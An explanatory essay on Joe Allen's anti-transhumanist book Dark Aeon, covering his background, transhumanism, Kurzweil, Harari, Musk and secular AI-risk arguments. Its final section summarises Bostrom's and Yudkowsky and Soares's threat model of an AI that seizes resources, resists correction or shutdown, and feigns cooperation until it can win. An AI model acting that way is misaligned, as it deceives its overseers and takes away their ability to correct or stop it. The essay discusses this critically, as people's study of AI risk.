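# Joe Allen's Dark Aeon: Transhumanism and the War Against Humanity

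## The book, its author and the movement it attacks

Joe Allen's *Dark Aeon: Transhumanism and the War Against Humanity* (2023) is a polemic against transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to go beyond the limits of human biology. Allen was then the "transhumanism editor" of *War Room*, a political talk show, and he wrote for the populist right, the anti-establishment and nationalist wing of American conservatism. He argues that the drive to merge people with machines has become a religion, and that its success would end humanity as we know it.

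War Room Books, an imprint of Skyhorse Publishing, released the 504-page hardback in the United States on August 29, 2023. Some sellers in Germany and New Zealand list the same edition with a November 23 date, presumably because copies reached them later.

The book opens with a foreword by Steve Bannon, the show's host, and a preface. Its three parts are "Selling the 'Inevitable'", "The Pentagram of Power" and "A Reflected Inversion", followed by an appendix, "My 55-Point Plan to Stay Human", and notes. On the British podcast Hearts of Oak (2023), the host said the book had thirteen chapters that read like separate essays, and Allen agreed that a reader could start anywhere. Chapter 2 covers the origins of the movement and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, chapter 4 evolutionary thinking and its spread into technology, and chapter 5 the pandemic as a push toward digital life. Chapter 7 compares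 the historian Yuval Noah Harari with Elon Musk. Muehlenberg (2025), in *Musk, Harari, and AI*, gives its title as "Homo Deus – A Man of Wealth and Taste", which combines the title of a Harari book with a line from the Rolling Stones' "Sympathy for the Devil". Allen's favorite is chapter 8, on "mad prophets", people with schizophrenia or drug-damaged minds who, in his view, sensed the coming technology symbolically as early as the 1700s. Part Three turns to religion, with a chapter of Christian confession, "Images of Jesus", and another called "Virtual Gnosis".

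### The title

Gnosticism is a modern label for a cluster of religious movements from the first centuries CE, many of them Christian, whose followers sought salvation through *gnosis*, direct knowledge of the divine. Many of them told a myth in which the true God is remote from the physical world. A series of divine beings, the aeons, flows out from this God. One of the last, Sophia (Greek for "wisdom"), tries to create alone and falls from grace. Her misshapen offspring, the Demiurge, makes the material world and rules it through lesser powers, the archons. *Gnostic Myth and Film* (2025), a podcast episode from Harvard's Center for the Study of World Religions, presents the Demiurge as a kind of totalitarian and his creation as a dystopia. Human beings live in the material world with a spark of the higher world in them, but mostly do not remember where the spark came from.

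*Aeon* is also the Greek word for an age. Allen told Hearts of Oak that he meant both the dark period he expects and the Gnostic beings, and that he and Bannon had argued over whether the word should be "eon" or "aeon". The "war against humanity" in the subtitle also has two meanings. The first is a war against the idea of being human, since transhumanists treat the human being as something to surpass. The second is literal, since some writers expect machines to replace or kill people, and a few of those writers welcome the prospect.

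A robot named Sophia links the ancient myth to the present. Hanson Robotics, a Hong Kong company, switched on the humanoid machine in 2016, and Saudi Arabia granted it citizenship a year later. The publisher's description of Allen's book makes the robot the symbol of a rising "techno-religion", Allen's name for belief in technology as a source of salvation, immortality and a machine god. The description also traces the robot's name to the fallen aeon. The name by itself is weak evidence of that link, because Sophia is an ordinary given name and the Greek word for wisdom would suit a talking robot without the myth.

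In his more considered argument, Allen regards Gnosticism as an inversion of the Christian story, with the maker of the world recast as its villain, and transhumanism as a further inversion of the Gnostic story. Part Three takes its title from this idea. In the Geopolitics & Empire interview *Are Demon-Invoking Gnostic Esotericists Behind All of Our Woes?*, he rejected the habit, common in conspiracy culture, of treating transhumanism or Marxism as rebranded Gnosticism, and pointed out that the aims of transhumanists and Gnostics partly conflict. Gnostics want to escape the material world, for example, while engineers want to rebuild it.

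### Joe Allen before the book

Allen says he spent most of his adult life between the arena and academia. As an undergraduate at the University of Tennessee in Knoxville, he worked as a stagehand, noticed the men climbing in the rafters and decided he would rather do that than carry boxes. He worked as a rigger for about fifteen years, hanging lights, loudspeakers and motorized trusses for touring shows, and audited university courses during the long gaps in the work. He later took a master's degree at Boston University, where he studied cognitive science and human evolution as they bear on religion, according to the biography in Lit Hub's *Joe Allen on Transhumanism and the War Against Humanity*. His articles ran in conservative and religious magazines, including *The Federalist* and *Salvo*.

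Allen's work as a rigger matters to his argument. Shortly before publication, he told The Federalist's radio program that he had loved the work but had come to distrust what it served. He said he had watched from above as crowds in America, Europe and Asia fell under the control of a "hypnotic machine" of light and sound, until they moved like insects. In his view, better content would not fix this, because the apparatus produces a passive kind of person whatever is on the stage. He also said he had worried about technology since his late teens, and conceded that he therefore began with a bias.

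When the pandemic shut the arenas, Allen, who objected to mask and vaccine rules, traveled the country and wrote. Early in 2021 Bannon read an article Allen had written for *The Federalist* on transhumanism and the hope of digital immortality. He had Allen on his show, *War Room*, and offered him a full-time job, which Allen kept until he began organizing against AI companies. Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, started *War Room* in 2019 as a daily political podcast and video program and broadcasts it from a basement near the US Capitol. It regularly ranks among the ten most popular political podcasts in the country, and a Brookings Institution study from early 2023 placed it among the leading podcast sources of false or unsubstantiated statements.

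### Transhumanism as its advocates see it

Transhumanists usually present themselves as heirs of the Enlightenment. Thomas (2024), in the critical study *The Politics and Ethics of Transhumanism*, traces this lineage to Francis Bacon, whose *New Atlantis* (1626) describes a society devoted to "the effecting of all things possible". In 1748 the French physician La Mettrie described the human being as a biological machine, which implied that people could understand its parts and eventually improve them. Later in the century, Condorcet asked whether human improvement must have a limit. The biologist Julian Huxley brought the word "transhumanism" into modern use in a 1957 essay, and an organized movement took shape around 1990, when the philosopher Max More set out its principles. In 1998 two other philosophers, Nick Bostrom and David Pearce, founded the World Transhumanist Association, which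 now operates as Humanity+.

Thomas sorts the movement's hopes into longer life, greater intelligence and greater wellbeing, and most of its internal disputes are about how to achieve them. One camp hopes to extend life through biotechnology. It includes Aubrey de Grey, who regards aging as damage that builds up in cells and tissues and that medicine could learn to repair at intervals. A rival camp favors mind uploading, believing that a person would continue without a body if their brain were scanned in enough detail and the pattern run on a computer. Transhumanists disagree about whether the result would be that person or only a copy.

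Transhumanists who doubt that machines will soon outthink people favor raising human intelligence through genetic engineering and drugs. Others want to connect the brain to a computer, and devices that do this already exist. Musk's company Neuralink sets a coin-sized processor into the skull and runs about a thousand hair-thin electrodes into the brain tissue beneath. Allen described its best-known animal experiment to The Federalist. A macaque learned to play the video game Pong with a joystick, for sips of banana smoothie, while implants on both sides of its motor cortex recorded the brain activity that went with each movement. The researchers then unplugged the joystick. The monkey kept playing, at first still moving the disconnected joystick and later without one, because the computer was now reading the intended movements from its brain. Similar devices already let some paralyzed people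 type. Musk's larger aim is to give people a way to steer AI once it overtakes them.

That fear depends on ideas from the branch that now dominates the discussion. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means an AI able to do most intellectual tasks that people can do. Superintelligence means an AI far more capable than people in almost all fields. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good described how AGI might lead to superintelligence. Designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine better at it than its makers could design a still better machine, and so on. In 1993 the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge popularized the term "the Singularity" for the outcome, a predicted point at which machine intelligence improves so fast that it transforms human life in ways no one can forecast.

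The moral case for transhumanism starts from medicine. Transhumanists observe that nobody thinks it wrong to cure cancer or restore sight, and that aging causes more disease and death than any single illness. Bostrom made the point in 2005 with a fable about a kingdom that feeds its people to a dragon every day and has convinced itself that this is natural, even dignified. Pearce extends the argument from death to pain, maintaining in a line Thomas quotes that "only hi-tech solutions can ever eradicate suffering from the world". Advocates also argue from liberty, defending "morphological freedom", the right of each person to modify their own body or to refuse modification. The movement's libertarian wing, strong in Silicon Valley, asks for little more than this freedom. Its left wing, whose best-known figure is the sociologist James Hughes, also wants society to ensure that enhancement reaches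 everyone.

Allen uses the word "transhumanism" more widely than any of them. To him it is "the great merger of humankind with the Machine", and it is already under way among billions of smartphone users. Thomas offers a useful check by separating transhumanism, a philosophy that people hold, from "technogenesis", the long process in which people and their tools change each other. A farmer with a smartphone takes part in the process without subscribing to the philosophy. Bostrom is stricter still, and counts a person as transhuman only if they have at least one capacity well beyond anything a human now has. Allen's broad usage has the strength of connecting remote speculation to his readers' everyday habits. But it also lets him count many things that nobody in the movement caused as evidence of its advance.

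### Kurzweil's arithmetic

Ray Kurzweil, who built early reading machines for the blind and later joined Google, has done more than anyone to put dates on these hopes, though he rejects the label "transhumanist". He argues that progress compounds because engineers use each generation of computers to design the next, a pattern he named the law of accelerating returns. People, he says, forecast as if progress came in equal steps. If each step is twice as long as the last, thirty steps starting at one yard cover about a billion yards, where equal steps would cover thirty. He charts computing power per dollar from the electromechanical machines of around 1900, before the microchip, and finds that it kept rising because a new technology took over whenever the existing one neared its limits.

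*The Singularity Is Near* (2005) uses the curve to predict dates. Kurzweil estimated that imitating a human brain takes about 10<sup>16</sup> calculations per second, and expected a thousand dollars to buy that much by around 2020. He expected the software to take longer. He thought that ever finer brain scans would reveal the brain's methods, and that by 2029 a machine would pass a demanding Turing test, in which judges question a person and a computer by text and try to tell them apart. He had already made a $20,000 bet on that date in 2002 with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor.

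Kurzweil gets the second date, 2045, by extending the same curve. He calculates that by the mid-2040s a thousand dollars would buy 10<sup>26</sup> calculations per second. If the world then spent a trillion dollars a year on computing, it would add 10<sup>35</sup> calculations per second each year. Ten billion human brains, at 10<sup>16</sup> each, total 10<sup>26</sup>, so the capacity added each year would be a billion times that of all living people. Kurzweil chose 2045 as the year of the Singularity because he thought a change that large deserved the name. On his timetable, machines first overtake people much earlier.

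Kurzweil's argument is weak where it moves from computation to intelligence. Microsoft's co-founder Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves challenged this step in 2011. They argued that the more deeply scientists study the brain, the more complexity they find, so understanding slows down even as chips speed up. Kurzweil replied that the genome, once compressed, holds only about 50 million bytes, which limits how complicated the brain's basic design can be. The AI systems that followed owed little to brain scans. Engineers trained large neural networks on enormous quantities of text, and much of the progress came from abundant computing, which supports the first half of Kurzweil's argument more than the second.

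In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) he kept both dates and predicted that in the 2030s people would begin linking their brains to the cloud through microscopic devices in the bloodstream. By December 2026 AI agents were often finishing software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI had proved some of the most famous conjectures in mathematics. 2029 now looks like a reasonable forecast, and possibly a late one, at least for intellectual work.

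Allen calls the Singularity "a colonialist dream at best", but his argument depends little on whether it arrives on the predicted dates. He told The Federalist that no futurist gets even eighty percent right and that the visionaries contradict one another, but that the predictions of fifty or a hundred years ago, averaged out, have broadly come true. He expects the same of Kurzweil's generation. He thinks material reality will limit them to perhaps half of what they dreamed, which he already considers too much.

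## How the book argues that transhumanism is a religion aimed at replacing people

The chapters of *Dark Aeon* are loosely joined, but the argument has a clear order. Allen says that smartphones have already begun to merge people with machines, and that chatbots, implants and gene editing will deepen the merger. In his view, the people driving it hold what amounts to a religion. He argues that companies and governments present the outcome as inevitable, and that the pandemic got the public used to it. Ordinary people then lose their work, skills and culture, he says, and at the extreme machines replace them altogether. Allen concludes that people must refuse the merger while they still can.

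### From the phone to the implant

Allen thinks of a cyborg as a two-way control system in which the person steers the machine, the machine influences the person, and the balance between the two can shift. He told Hearts of Oak that phone users believe they are in charge because nobody tells them what to order from Uber Eats or whom to befriend. In his view, propaganda has already planted many of the desires they act on, while companies and governments record the results.

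Chatbots worry Allen more, because people use language to make meaning. He expects schools to give every child an AI tutor. He told The Federalist that a child who learns early that the machine has most of the answers will come to treat it as a mentor and companion, and may never master the skills that kept earlier generations alive. If the systems then fail, few people will know how to manage without them.

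Allen grants that brain implants do obvious good when they let a paralyzed person speak to their family again. He objects to the next stage, enhancing healthy people, which Musk and Tom Oxley of the implant company Synchron have both said they want to do. In a passage quoted in *The Darkside of AI*, an Academy of Ideas video essay built around excerpts from the book, Allen writes that many techno-optimists see progress ending with an implant in every brain, "or at least, in every brain that counts." He told The Federalist that he himself expected only part of humanity to change so deeply.

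Allen argues that competition will push people from using phones to accepting brain implants. A worker whose rivals use AI must use it too or fall behind, and once a technology becomes necessary for taking part in society, he writes, "rejection is no longer an option." This is the best part of his case. Without it the argument would be a slippery slope, since owning a phone doesn't commit anyone to brain surgery. Banks, employers and schools increasingly assume that everyone has a smartphone, though no law requires one. The precedent is weaker for implants, because surgery carries risks that a phone does not. By September 2025 Neuralink had operated on twelve people, according to Current Affairs' *Don't Let Elon Musk Implant a Device in Your Skull*, though another 10,000 were on its waiting list.

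### A creed with many sects

Allen sums up the techno-religion in three sentences: "Its mythos is science. Its ethos is calculation. Its salvific principle is technology." Its creation story is evolution, which begins with atoms in a void, produces the human brain and continues in machines. In The American Spectator's *Techno-Religion Will Snare the Unbeliever* (2024), Allen argues that people who see no higher intelligence in such a universe, but still want one, will try to build it. The techno-religion also offers immortality through mind uploading.

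Allen treats Kurzweil as transhumanism's chief prophet. He objects less to Kurzweil's predicted dates than to how Kurzweil uses them. In Blaze Media's *There's an insidious movement sweeping across the globe* (2023), Allen said that transhumanists take scientific fact and play it forward "into something like religious prophecy". He also dislikes the future Kurzweil predicts, in which nobody can tell human from machine and anyone who declines to join becomes irrelevant. Kurzweil's reply when asked whether God exists, "Not yet", lends some support to Allen's religious reading. The reply also appears in Liberal Currents' *Elon Musk's Artificial God*.

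The other evidence varies in quality. A few people do worship AI. VoegelinView's *Technological Religions* reports that the engineer Anthony Levandowski reopened his AI church, Way of the Future, in 2023 and claimed that several thousand people were interested. Guillaume Verdon, who started the "effective accelerationist" movement for faster technological growth, has called it a "meta-religion" that could fill a "religion-shaped void". But Allen also relies on a 2013 blog post in which Sam Altman, later head of OpenAI, mused that the most successful founders want to create "something closer to a religion". That remark is about ambition and motivation, and is little evidence of what Altman worships. The claim that Google's co-founder Larry Page wants to build a "digital god" comes from Musk, a competitor who had fallen out with him.

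Allen calls transhumanism a heterodox religion "roiled by internal disputes", and compares its older believers to Catholics and the newer factions to Lutherans and Anglicans fighting online. He also tells his readers on the right that the movement is not purely globalist, leftist or secular, because nationalists, libertarians, religious fundamentalists and people campaigning for higher birth rates embrace the same technologies. He predicts that cyborgs will vote and spend as readily as "legacy humans", his term for people not modified by technology. His example of a supporter on the right is the investor Marc Andreessen, whom he describes as an American nationalist and fierce anti-communist, and who names the conservative writers Paul Johnson and Thomas Sowell as patron saints in his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto".

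Allen honestly concedes that devout Christians and nationalists will build the same machines for their own reasons, but this weakens his argument. If he is right about them, the techno-religion cannot be the main cause of the merger between humans and machines, because competition would drive most of it anyway.

### What a religious pattern proves

Scholars of religion made the comparison before Allen, and in more detail. Robert Geraci gave the name "Apocalyptic AI" to ideas he found in Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec. Geraci and Robinson (2019), in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, describe its four parts. Believers divide the world into mind and body, or software and hardware. They feel alienated because biological minds learn slowly and bodies die. They expect a glorious new world of computation to end this alienation, and they expect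 to enter it by uploading their minds. Geraci finds the same structure in Jewish and Christian apocalyptic texts, including 2 Baruch and Revelation. He also finds a parallel to the thousand-year reign of Christ, since believers expect technology to create a paradise on Earth first and end biological life only later.

Allen has good support for the pattern, but a belief can resemble a religious one and still be true. Whether a machine can do a mathematician's work depends on the machine, and Kurzweil's forecasts on that point have held up fairly well. The resemblance is a better reason for suspicion where the evidence is thin and people badly want the belief to be true, as with immortality. Kurzweil and the physician Terry Grossman told readers that they could "live long enough to live forever", and The New York Review of Books reported that an earlier book of theirs cited about a thousand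 scientific and medical sources. But no number of studies of today's medicine could show that a cure for death will arrive in time for a particular reader.

The pattern does not make the aims bad either. Many American abolitionists expected the kingdom of God on Earth, and they were right about slavery. Both sides show the pattern. In the same symposium, Beth Singler argues that anxiety lies behind both the hopeful and the despairing visions of AI. Allen's own story has a false god and a faithful remnant, "clinging to our bibles and guns under a cyborg theocracy."

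Allen would probably accept the description. He is a Christian, and he objects to homemade gods because he believes a real one exists. He is accusing the technologists of idolatry, which will not persuade readers who do not share that belief. Greg Epstein, who trained as secular humanist clergy, reaches a similar diagnosis without relying on God in *Silicon Valley's Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*, where he finds digital deities and threats of damnation. Secular readers can still take a warning about power from Allen's charge, because people who think they are bringing salvation may accept a great deal of harm to others on the way.

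### "Inevitable" progress and the pandemic

Allen puts "inevitable" in quotation marks because the people who predict the merger often have the money to make it happen, and a public that believes them will not resist. He denies that they are plotting together, because they compete and quarrel too much. "It's worse than a conspiracy," he told Hearts of Oak. If the World Economic Forum disappeared, the work would continue in Silicon Valley, and if both disappeared, it would continue in Shenzhen. He compares these centers to mushrooms growing from one underground fungus, the human lust for power. But if ambition and rivalry produce the technology everywhere, its promoters have some reason to call it inevitable.

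Allen presents the pandemic as a rehearsal. Chapter 7 recalls that Harari spoke to the Forum in January 2020 about the "twin revolutions" of information technology and biotechnology. Months later, in what Allen calls the "Great Germ Panic", executives and politicians pushed their subjects into a "techno-hell" of lockdowns, contact-tracing apps, vaccine passports and Zoom calls, as Muehlenberg quotes him. Much of daily life did move onto screens, and some of it stayed there. Allen's fear of digital money also has a precedent in February 2022, when the Canadian government had banks freeze accounts linked to a truckers' protest. Allen adds that such a protest would be impossible in a country of self-driving trucks, because someone could switch the trucks off.

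Other parts of the rehearsal ended before the book came out. England and Wales closed their contact-tracing app in April 2023, and the European Union's law on Covid certificates lapsed that June. The digital habits that survived were mostly ones people found convenient, which fits Allen's account of seduction by gadgets better than his account of coercion.

Allen's medical claims are the least reliable part of the book. He counts the mRNA vaccines among the first transhumanist products to reach the public, and complains of "widely ignored adverse event reports". In the Hearts of Oak interview, he cited heart attacks and people who "died suddenly" as evidence of damage beyond dispute. He also dismissed many vaccine rumors as "hooey" and made fun of the panic about nanobots. An mRNA vaccine gives cells temporary instructions for making a viral protein, and does not rewrite their DNA. It did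 cause rare cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, mostly in young men. Regulators found that risk partly through the reports Allen says were widely ignored. Such reports cannot by themselves show that a vaccine caused a death, because anyone can file one after any illness.

### Harari and the useless class

Allen relies mainly on Harari, whom many of his readers detest, for his account of what happens next. In *Homo Deus*, Harari argues that intelligence is separating from consciousness. Over fifty years, computers have become far more capable without coming any closer to feeling anything, and armies and companies need only the capability. A self-driving taxi, for example, earns more than a human driver even though it feels nothing. Harari expects machines to replace clerks, lawyers, doctors and soldiers for the same reason, until a large "useless class" has no economic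 value to anyone.

He then describes Dataism, a belief system suited to such a world, which holds that the universe consists of data flows and that a thing's worth depends on what it adds to them. Allen says its highest virtue is to increase the flow of data, including one's own private data, and its worst sin is to block it. He calls this "Scientism rolling on the floor and speaking in tongues."

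Conservative writers often treat Harari as the architect of transhumanism. *Technocrats & Misanthropes*, published in Salvo, a magazine Allen also wrote for, refers to his "dystopian designs". Allen is fairer to Harari, saying that he "doesn't exactly promote radical technology" and handles these ideas "like a child inspecting a loaded handgun." He finds Harari's writing mostly neutral, with moments of real aversion, but thinks Harari can sound like a true believer in lectures. For example, Harari said his best guess for keeping superfluous people occupied was "a combination of drugs and computer games" (quoted in Mind Matters, 2022).

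*Homo Deus* largely supports Allen. Harari attributes Dataism to its followers, warns of a police state that could monitor people's brains, and asks readers to treat his scenarios as possibilities they can still prevent. He closes with questions, including, as Chace quotes it in *Week Three*, what will happen when unconscious algorithms "know us better than we know ourselves". But Harari is not quite a neutral reporter, because for most of the book he presents the idea that organisms are algorithms as settled science and seriously questions it only near the end. *Are We Algorithms*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls his "end of humanism" a narrative choice that closes off other futures.

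Allen also conflates two of Harari's predictions. He writes as if "unenhanced humans" become the useless class because they lack upgrades. In *Homo Deus*, automation alone is enough to make people unemployable, and the rise of an upgraded elite is a separate prediction. This matters for Allen's argument because people could refuse every implant and still lose their jobs.

### Musk's protection against his own machines

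Allen is harsher on Musk than on Harari, though he told The Federalist that he likes Musk better than any other tech oligarch. He accuses Musk of building what Harari only discusses. In Salvo's *Resist the Technocracy!*, Allen calls Musk a Trojan Tesla with an army of robots hidden inside.

Musk's reasoning starts from a fear that Allen shares, that AI will overtake people and leave them few ways to understand or control it. According to Salvo's *Chipped Hands, Chipped Heads*, Musk said in 2017 that people are already partly cyborgs, but that thumbs on a touchscreen make a slow connection. Neuralink would make it faster. *The Question Concerning Technology* (2017) quotes Musk as saying that with a close enough link, AI "wouldn't be 'other'", because it would be part of the user.

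Musk helped fund the founding of OpenAI in 2015, and in 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Allen says Musk launched his own AI company, xAI, about a month later. Musk described the project that April and formally announced the company in July. Allen calls this naive at best and cynical at worst. As Allen describes the plan, the public would have to merge with machines to survive, and the machines would come from the few inventors who created the danger.

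Musk's position is inconsistent, though he could answer that others would build the technology anyway and he would rather help steer it. The engineering is a bigger problem. An implant that reads intended movements works like a faster keyboard. It may help people give orders to an AI, but it doesn't guarantee that a far more intelligent system will follow them, and a device that can also write to the brain might give the AI more influence over the person. Musk's other safeguard is to build an AI so curious that it will keep people around because they are interesting. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton called that "a pretty flimsy thing to rest humanity on".

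### The "Greater Replacement"

Allen calls the replacement of people by machines the "Greater Replacement". He adapted the term from the "Great Replacement", a conspiracy theory that elites are deliberately replacing white populations through immigration. The gunman who killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch in 2019 used that name as the title of his manifesto. The resemblance extends to Allen's argument. He told Hearts of Oak that the twentieth century brought an invasion of every border, between nations, races, sexes and religions, and that the border between humans and machines is the last to go. He said people were failing to notice the technology just as they had failed to notice a "very rapid demographic transformation of America" until it was too late. He added that it would be "crazy" to say that transhumanism drives all of this.

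The phrase damages Allen's argument. Machines can take over work without anyone intending to harm a particular people, and Allen says there is no conspiracy. By borrowing the name of a racist conspiracy theory, he invites readers to blame immigrants and minorities, who have no special part in building AI and could lose their jobs to it like everyone else.

Allen does something similar with transgender people. According to a Goodreads review of the book, he mocks one person's pronouns and calls "trans ideology" a "slippery slope towards technological oblivion". One real link is that the entrepreneur Martine Rothblatt, a transgender woman and a transhumanist, published *From Transgender to Transhuman* in 2011. But most people who change sex want to live as ordinary men or women, not to go beyond the human body, and the hormones and surgery they use are decades old.

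The reviewer, a reader with a public health degree who posted in September 2024, also attacks Allen's sourcing. Allen had said he supplied "meticulous citation" so that nobody could accuse him of inventing things. The reviewer lists sweeping statements that have no citation, such as "Full speciation is almost certain to occur", a forecast that humanity will split into separate species. That complaint is fair, but some of the others unfairly demand sources for jokes or for Allen's impressions of university life.

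The reviewer's most serious accusation concerns Allen's use of *The Social Organism* (2016), a book about social media by Oliver Luckett and Michael Casey. Allen condemns what he calls Luckett's "genocidal metaphor", a comparison involving HIV. The reviewer alleges that Allen spliced the quotation together from seven paragraphs. In the reviewer's transcription, Luckett and Casey compare the slogan "Black Lives Matter" to the virus because both attack a whole system and keep mutating, and the system the slogan attacks is one that falls short of "race-blind inclusion and fairness". If that transcription is accurate, "genocidal" is a serious misreading. But the allegation comes from one reader, who gives two different locations in *Dark Aeon* for the same remark and admits to cutting much of the context from the longer quotation.

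### Saying no

Allen concludes that people should refuse transhumanism. He writes that the idea of placing "godlike computer software" above human life "needs to be strangled in its crib." The appendix, his 55-point plan, advises individuals on how to resist. One Goodreads reader singled out its advice to throw away the television, get a flip phone and love one's neighbor. Even the hostile reviewer found much of the plan "not unreasonable". In the Hearts of Oak interview, Allen reduced the remedy to deep religious faith and an obstinate habit of saying no, and he thought the pandemic had given people good practice at saying it.

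Personal refusal is a weak answer to the competition Allen describes. If a technology becomes compulsory once everyone else has it, one household keeping a flip phone will not change that. Allen acknowledged this difficulty when he asked how someone who rejects digital currency would buy anything once all money was digital, and said he had no definite answer. In 2023 he still expected American consumers to decide most of these questions through what they adopted. He called for the state to act only later.

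The Federalist's interviewer asked Allen where to draw the line between acceptable and unacceptable technology. Allen admitted that he did not answer this "very well in my book, in my coverage, in my life." He said every technology he had written about had some benefit, or nobody would have made it. He suggested asking who gains more from a device, its user or the company behind it, and what life with it would look like in the long term. A brain implant that lets a paralyzed patient speak easily passes the first test, but Allen wants healthy people to refuse much the same implant.

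## Where the book agrees and disagrees with secular arguments about AI risk

Many people who expect AI to end humanity have no religious objection to AI, and some of the best known are transhumanists. Allen borrows from these people, who make the secular argument that advanced AI could escape human control and cause a catastrophe, even human extinction. In 2023, hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the danger with pandemics and nuclear war.

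### The secular argument

Nick Bostrom gave the argument its standard form in *Superintelligence* (2014). Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, restated it for general readers in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The argument runs roughly as follows.

1. AI may come to surpass people at almost every intellectual task, including the design of better AI.
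2. Its makers do not know how to give it exactly the goals they intend.
3. Most goals would give a capable AI reasons to gather resources and to resist anyone who tried to correct it or switch it off.
4. People may therefore lose control for good, with no second attempt.

Yudkowsky and Soares emphasize how hard it is to set an AI's goals. Engineers adjust billions of numbers inside a network until its outputs score well, instead of writing in a modern AI's goals line by line. Nobody can reliably read the resulting goals off the numbers. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with evolution, which gave people a taste for sweet food because sugar supplied energy. People then invented sweeteners that supply almost none. An AI trained to be helpful might likewise end up pursuing something that only resembled helpfulness during training.

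Bostrom's best-known example is an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. It could make more with more metal and energy, and it would make fewer if somebody switched it off. So it has reasons to seize resources and protect itself even if it hates no one, and an AI with nearly any other goal would have the same reasons. Bostrom adds that such an AI might cooperate while it was weak and turn on people only once it could win.

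Critics often attack the claim about goals. Current chatbots usually understand what a person means by a request and do roughly that, which is better than Bostrom's examples led many readers to expect. Defenders reply that a safe AI and one biding its time could behave alike. That is a fair point, but it makes the argument hard to test, because good behavior can never be strong evidence against it.

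### What Allen takes from Bostrom

Allen told The Federalist that Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* was probably still the best primer on how AI could go wrong. He also described Bostrom as a transhumanist and a co-founder of the World Transhumanist Association. Bostrom, who published an essay called "Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up" in 2008, studies catastrophe partly because it would prevent a posthuman future. Allen uses Bostrom's warnings to argue against that future, which Bostrom hopes to reach safely.

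Allen writes, as quoted by the Academy of Ideas, that a sufficiently advanced AI "will blow humans away" at persuasion, deception, resource acquisition and military strategy. He adds that AIs free to rewrite their own code could multiply "like bacteria in an irradiated Petri dish." Bostrom would accept most of this, but he explains the danger by the usefulness of resources, while Allen points to the machine's strangeness. An AGI without a human body or life, Allen writes, would have an "utterly alien" mind. Strangeness alone doesn't make an AGI dangerous, since an alien mind might want nothing that people need. Later in the book, Allen calls rogue AI "nothing but a metaphor for man as he already is," whereas Yudkowsky and Soares mean it literally.

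### "Countdown to Gigadeath"

Allen says more about catastrophe in *Countdown to Gigadeath*, an essay on his site joebot.xyz. He probably wrote it in early 2023, because it mentions quarrels over ChatGPT, released in November 2022, and lists Musk under OpenAI rather than xAI. The book reworks at least one passage from the essay. In the essay, Allen says he is "more agnostic about superhuman AI than a true believer", and the next three sentences, about the empty promises of "techies" and the danger of ignoring them, appear unchanged in the book. The book extends his agnosticism to every transhumanist dream and adds that one direct hit would matter even if a thousand shots missed. Many secular writers likewise argue that a modest chance of an enormous loss justifies precautions.

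The title comes from Hugo de Garis, an Australian-born researcher who tried to build artificial brains. His word "artilect" is short for "artificial intellect", and "gigadeath" means the death of billions. De Garis (2001), a manuscript called *The Artilect War* that preceded his 2005 book of that name, has a chapter on each of the two sides he expected to fight. The Cosmists want to build godlike machines and regard the work as a religious quest, and the Terrans would kill to stop them. A later paper, also called *The Artilect War*, predicts that the question of "species dominance" will dominate global politics later this century. De Garis counts himself a Cosmist, though he expects the war to kill billions. Allen calls de Garis's vision the most gruesome of the transhumanist futures and "the most honest."

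In de Garis's story, people do the killing, possibly before anyone has finished an artilect, so the story doesn't depend on any of Bostrom's claims about machine goals. It depends on a political forecast, for which de Garis has little evidence beyond the violence of human history. Allen thinks a nuclear war with Russia or China is as likely to come first. Still, he keeps de Garis's division of humanity, writing that the real conflict is between people who accept a merger with machines and people who refuse it. He is plainly on the Terran side, but he doesn't call for their war. He tells readers that he is not urging them to smash machines "like a lunatic", and that physical attacks miss an enemy "which lurks in the soul".

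The essay is at its worst on China, where de Garis worked from 2006 to 2010. Allen admits that nobody knows how much technology de Garis passed on, then assumes anyway that de Garis helped the Chinese government. After introducing a research paper on Chinese AI and brain science, he declares that "the transhuman impulse runs through the Chinese soul." He relies mainly on a government researcher and the head of a Beijing AI institute, who can hardly speak for the whole country. The Americans and Europeans he quotes elsewhere in the essay have much the same ambitions.

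Allen also makes technical mistakes. AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that he says "shook me awake", taught itself go, chess and the Japanese game shogi. Allen adds "a number of video games", but DeepMind mastered those with other programs, including AlphaZero's successor MuZero. DeepMind also trained AlphaZero separately for each board game, so it was further from a general mind than he implies. He describes artilects as "basically AGI", although de Garis uses the word for machines trillions of trillions of times beyond the human level. He expected engineers to build AGI by combining separate abilities such as face recognition and robot control, but most of the progress since then has come from large general-purpose networks that learn many abilities together. These mistakes don't affect whether AI is dangerous, but they are a reason to rely on Bostrom rather than Allen for the technical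 details.

### Three ways it could turn out

Allen places himself "somewhere between the doubters and true believers" and admits this is "a tepid hedge." The hedge doesn't weaken his objection to advanced AI, because he objects whether or not it works. The table below reconstructs his position by sorting remarks from his book, essay and interviews under three possible outcomes. "Aligned" here means that the AI's goals and conduct match what its makers or humanity intend.

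| Outcome | Common secular judgment | Allen's objection |
|---|---|---|
| AI stalls below human level | No AI takeover, though fraud, job losses and other ordinary harms remain | People grow dependent, lose skills and become duller |
| Superintelligence arrives and is aligned | The result to hope for | People lose their purpose, and whoever owns the machines holds the power |
| Superintelligence arrives and is not aligned | Extinction or permanent loss of control | Enslavement or death under a god of human making |

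In 2023 Allen told The Federalist that AI might already have reached a cap, though he advised against counting on it, and AI has advanced a long way since. Even with a cap, he thought, people could end up "not in the matrix but in idiocracy", a reference to a comedy film about a future America too stupid to look after itself. In the essay he expects AI, in whatever form, to do at least as much harm as smartphones and the internet, which he says "have shredded organic culture."

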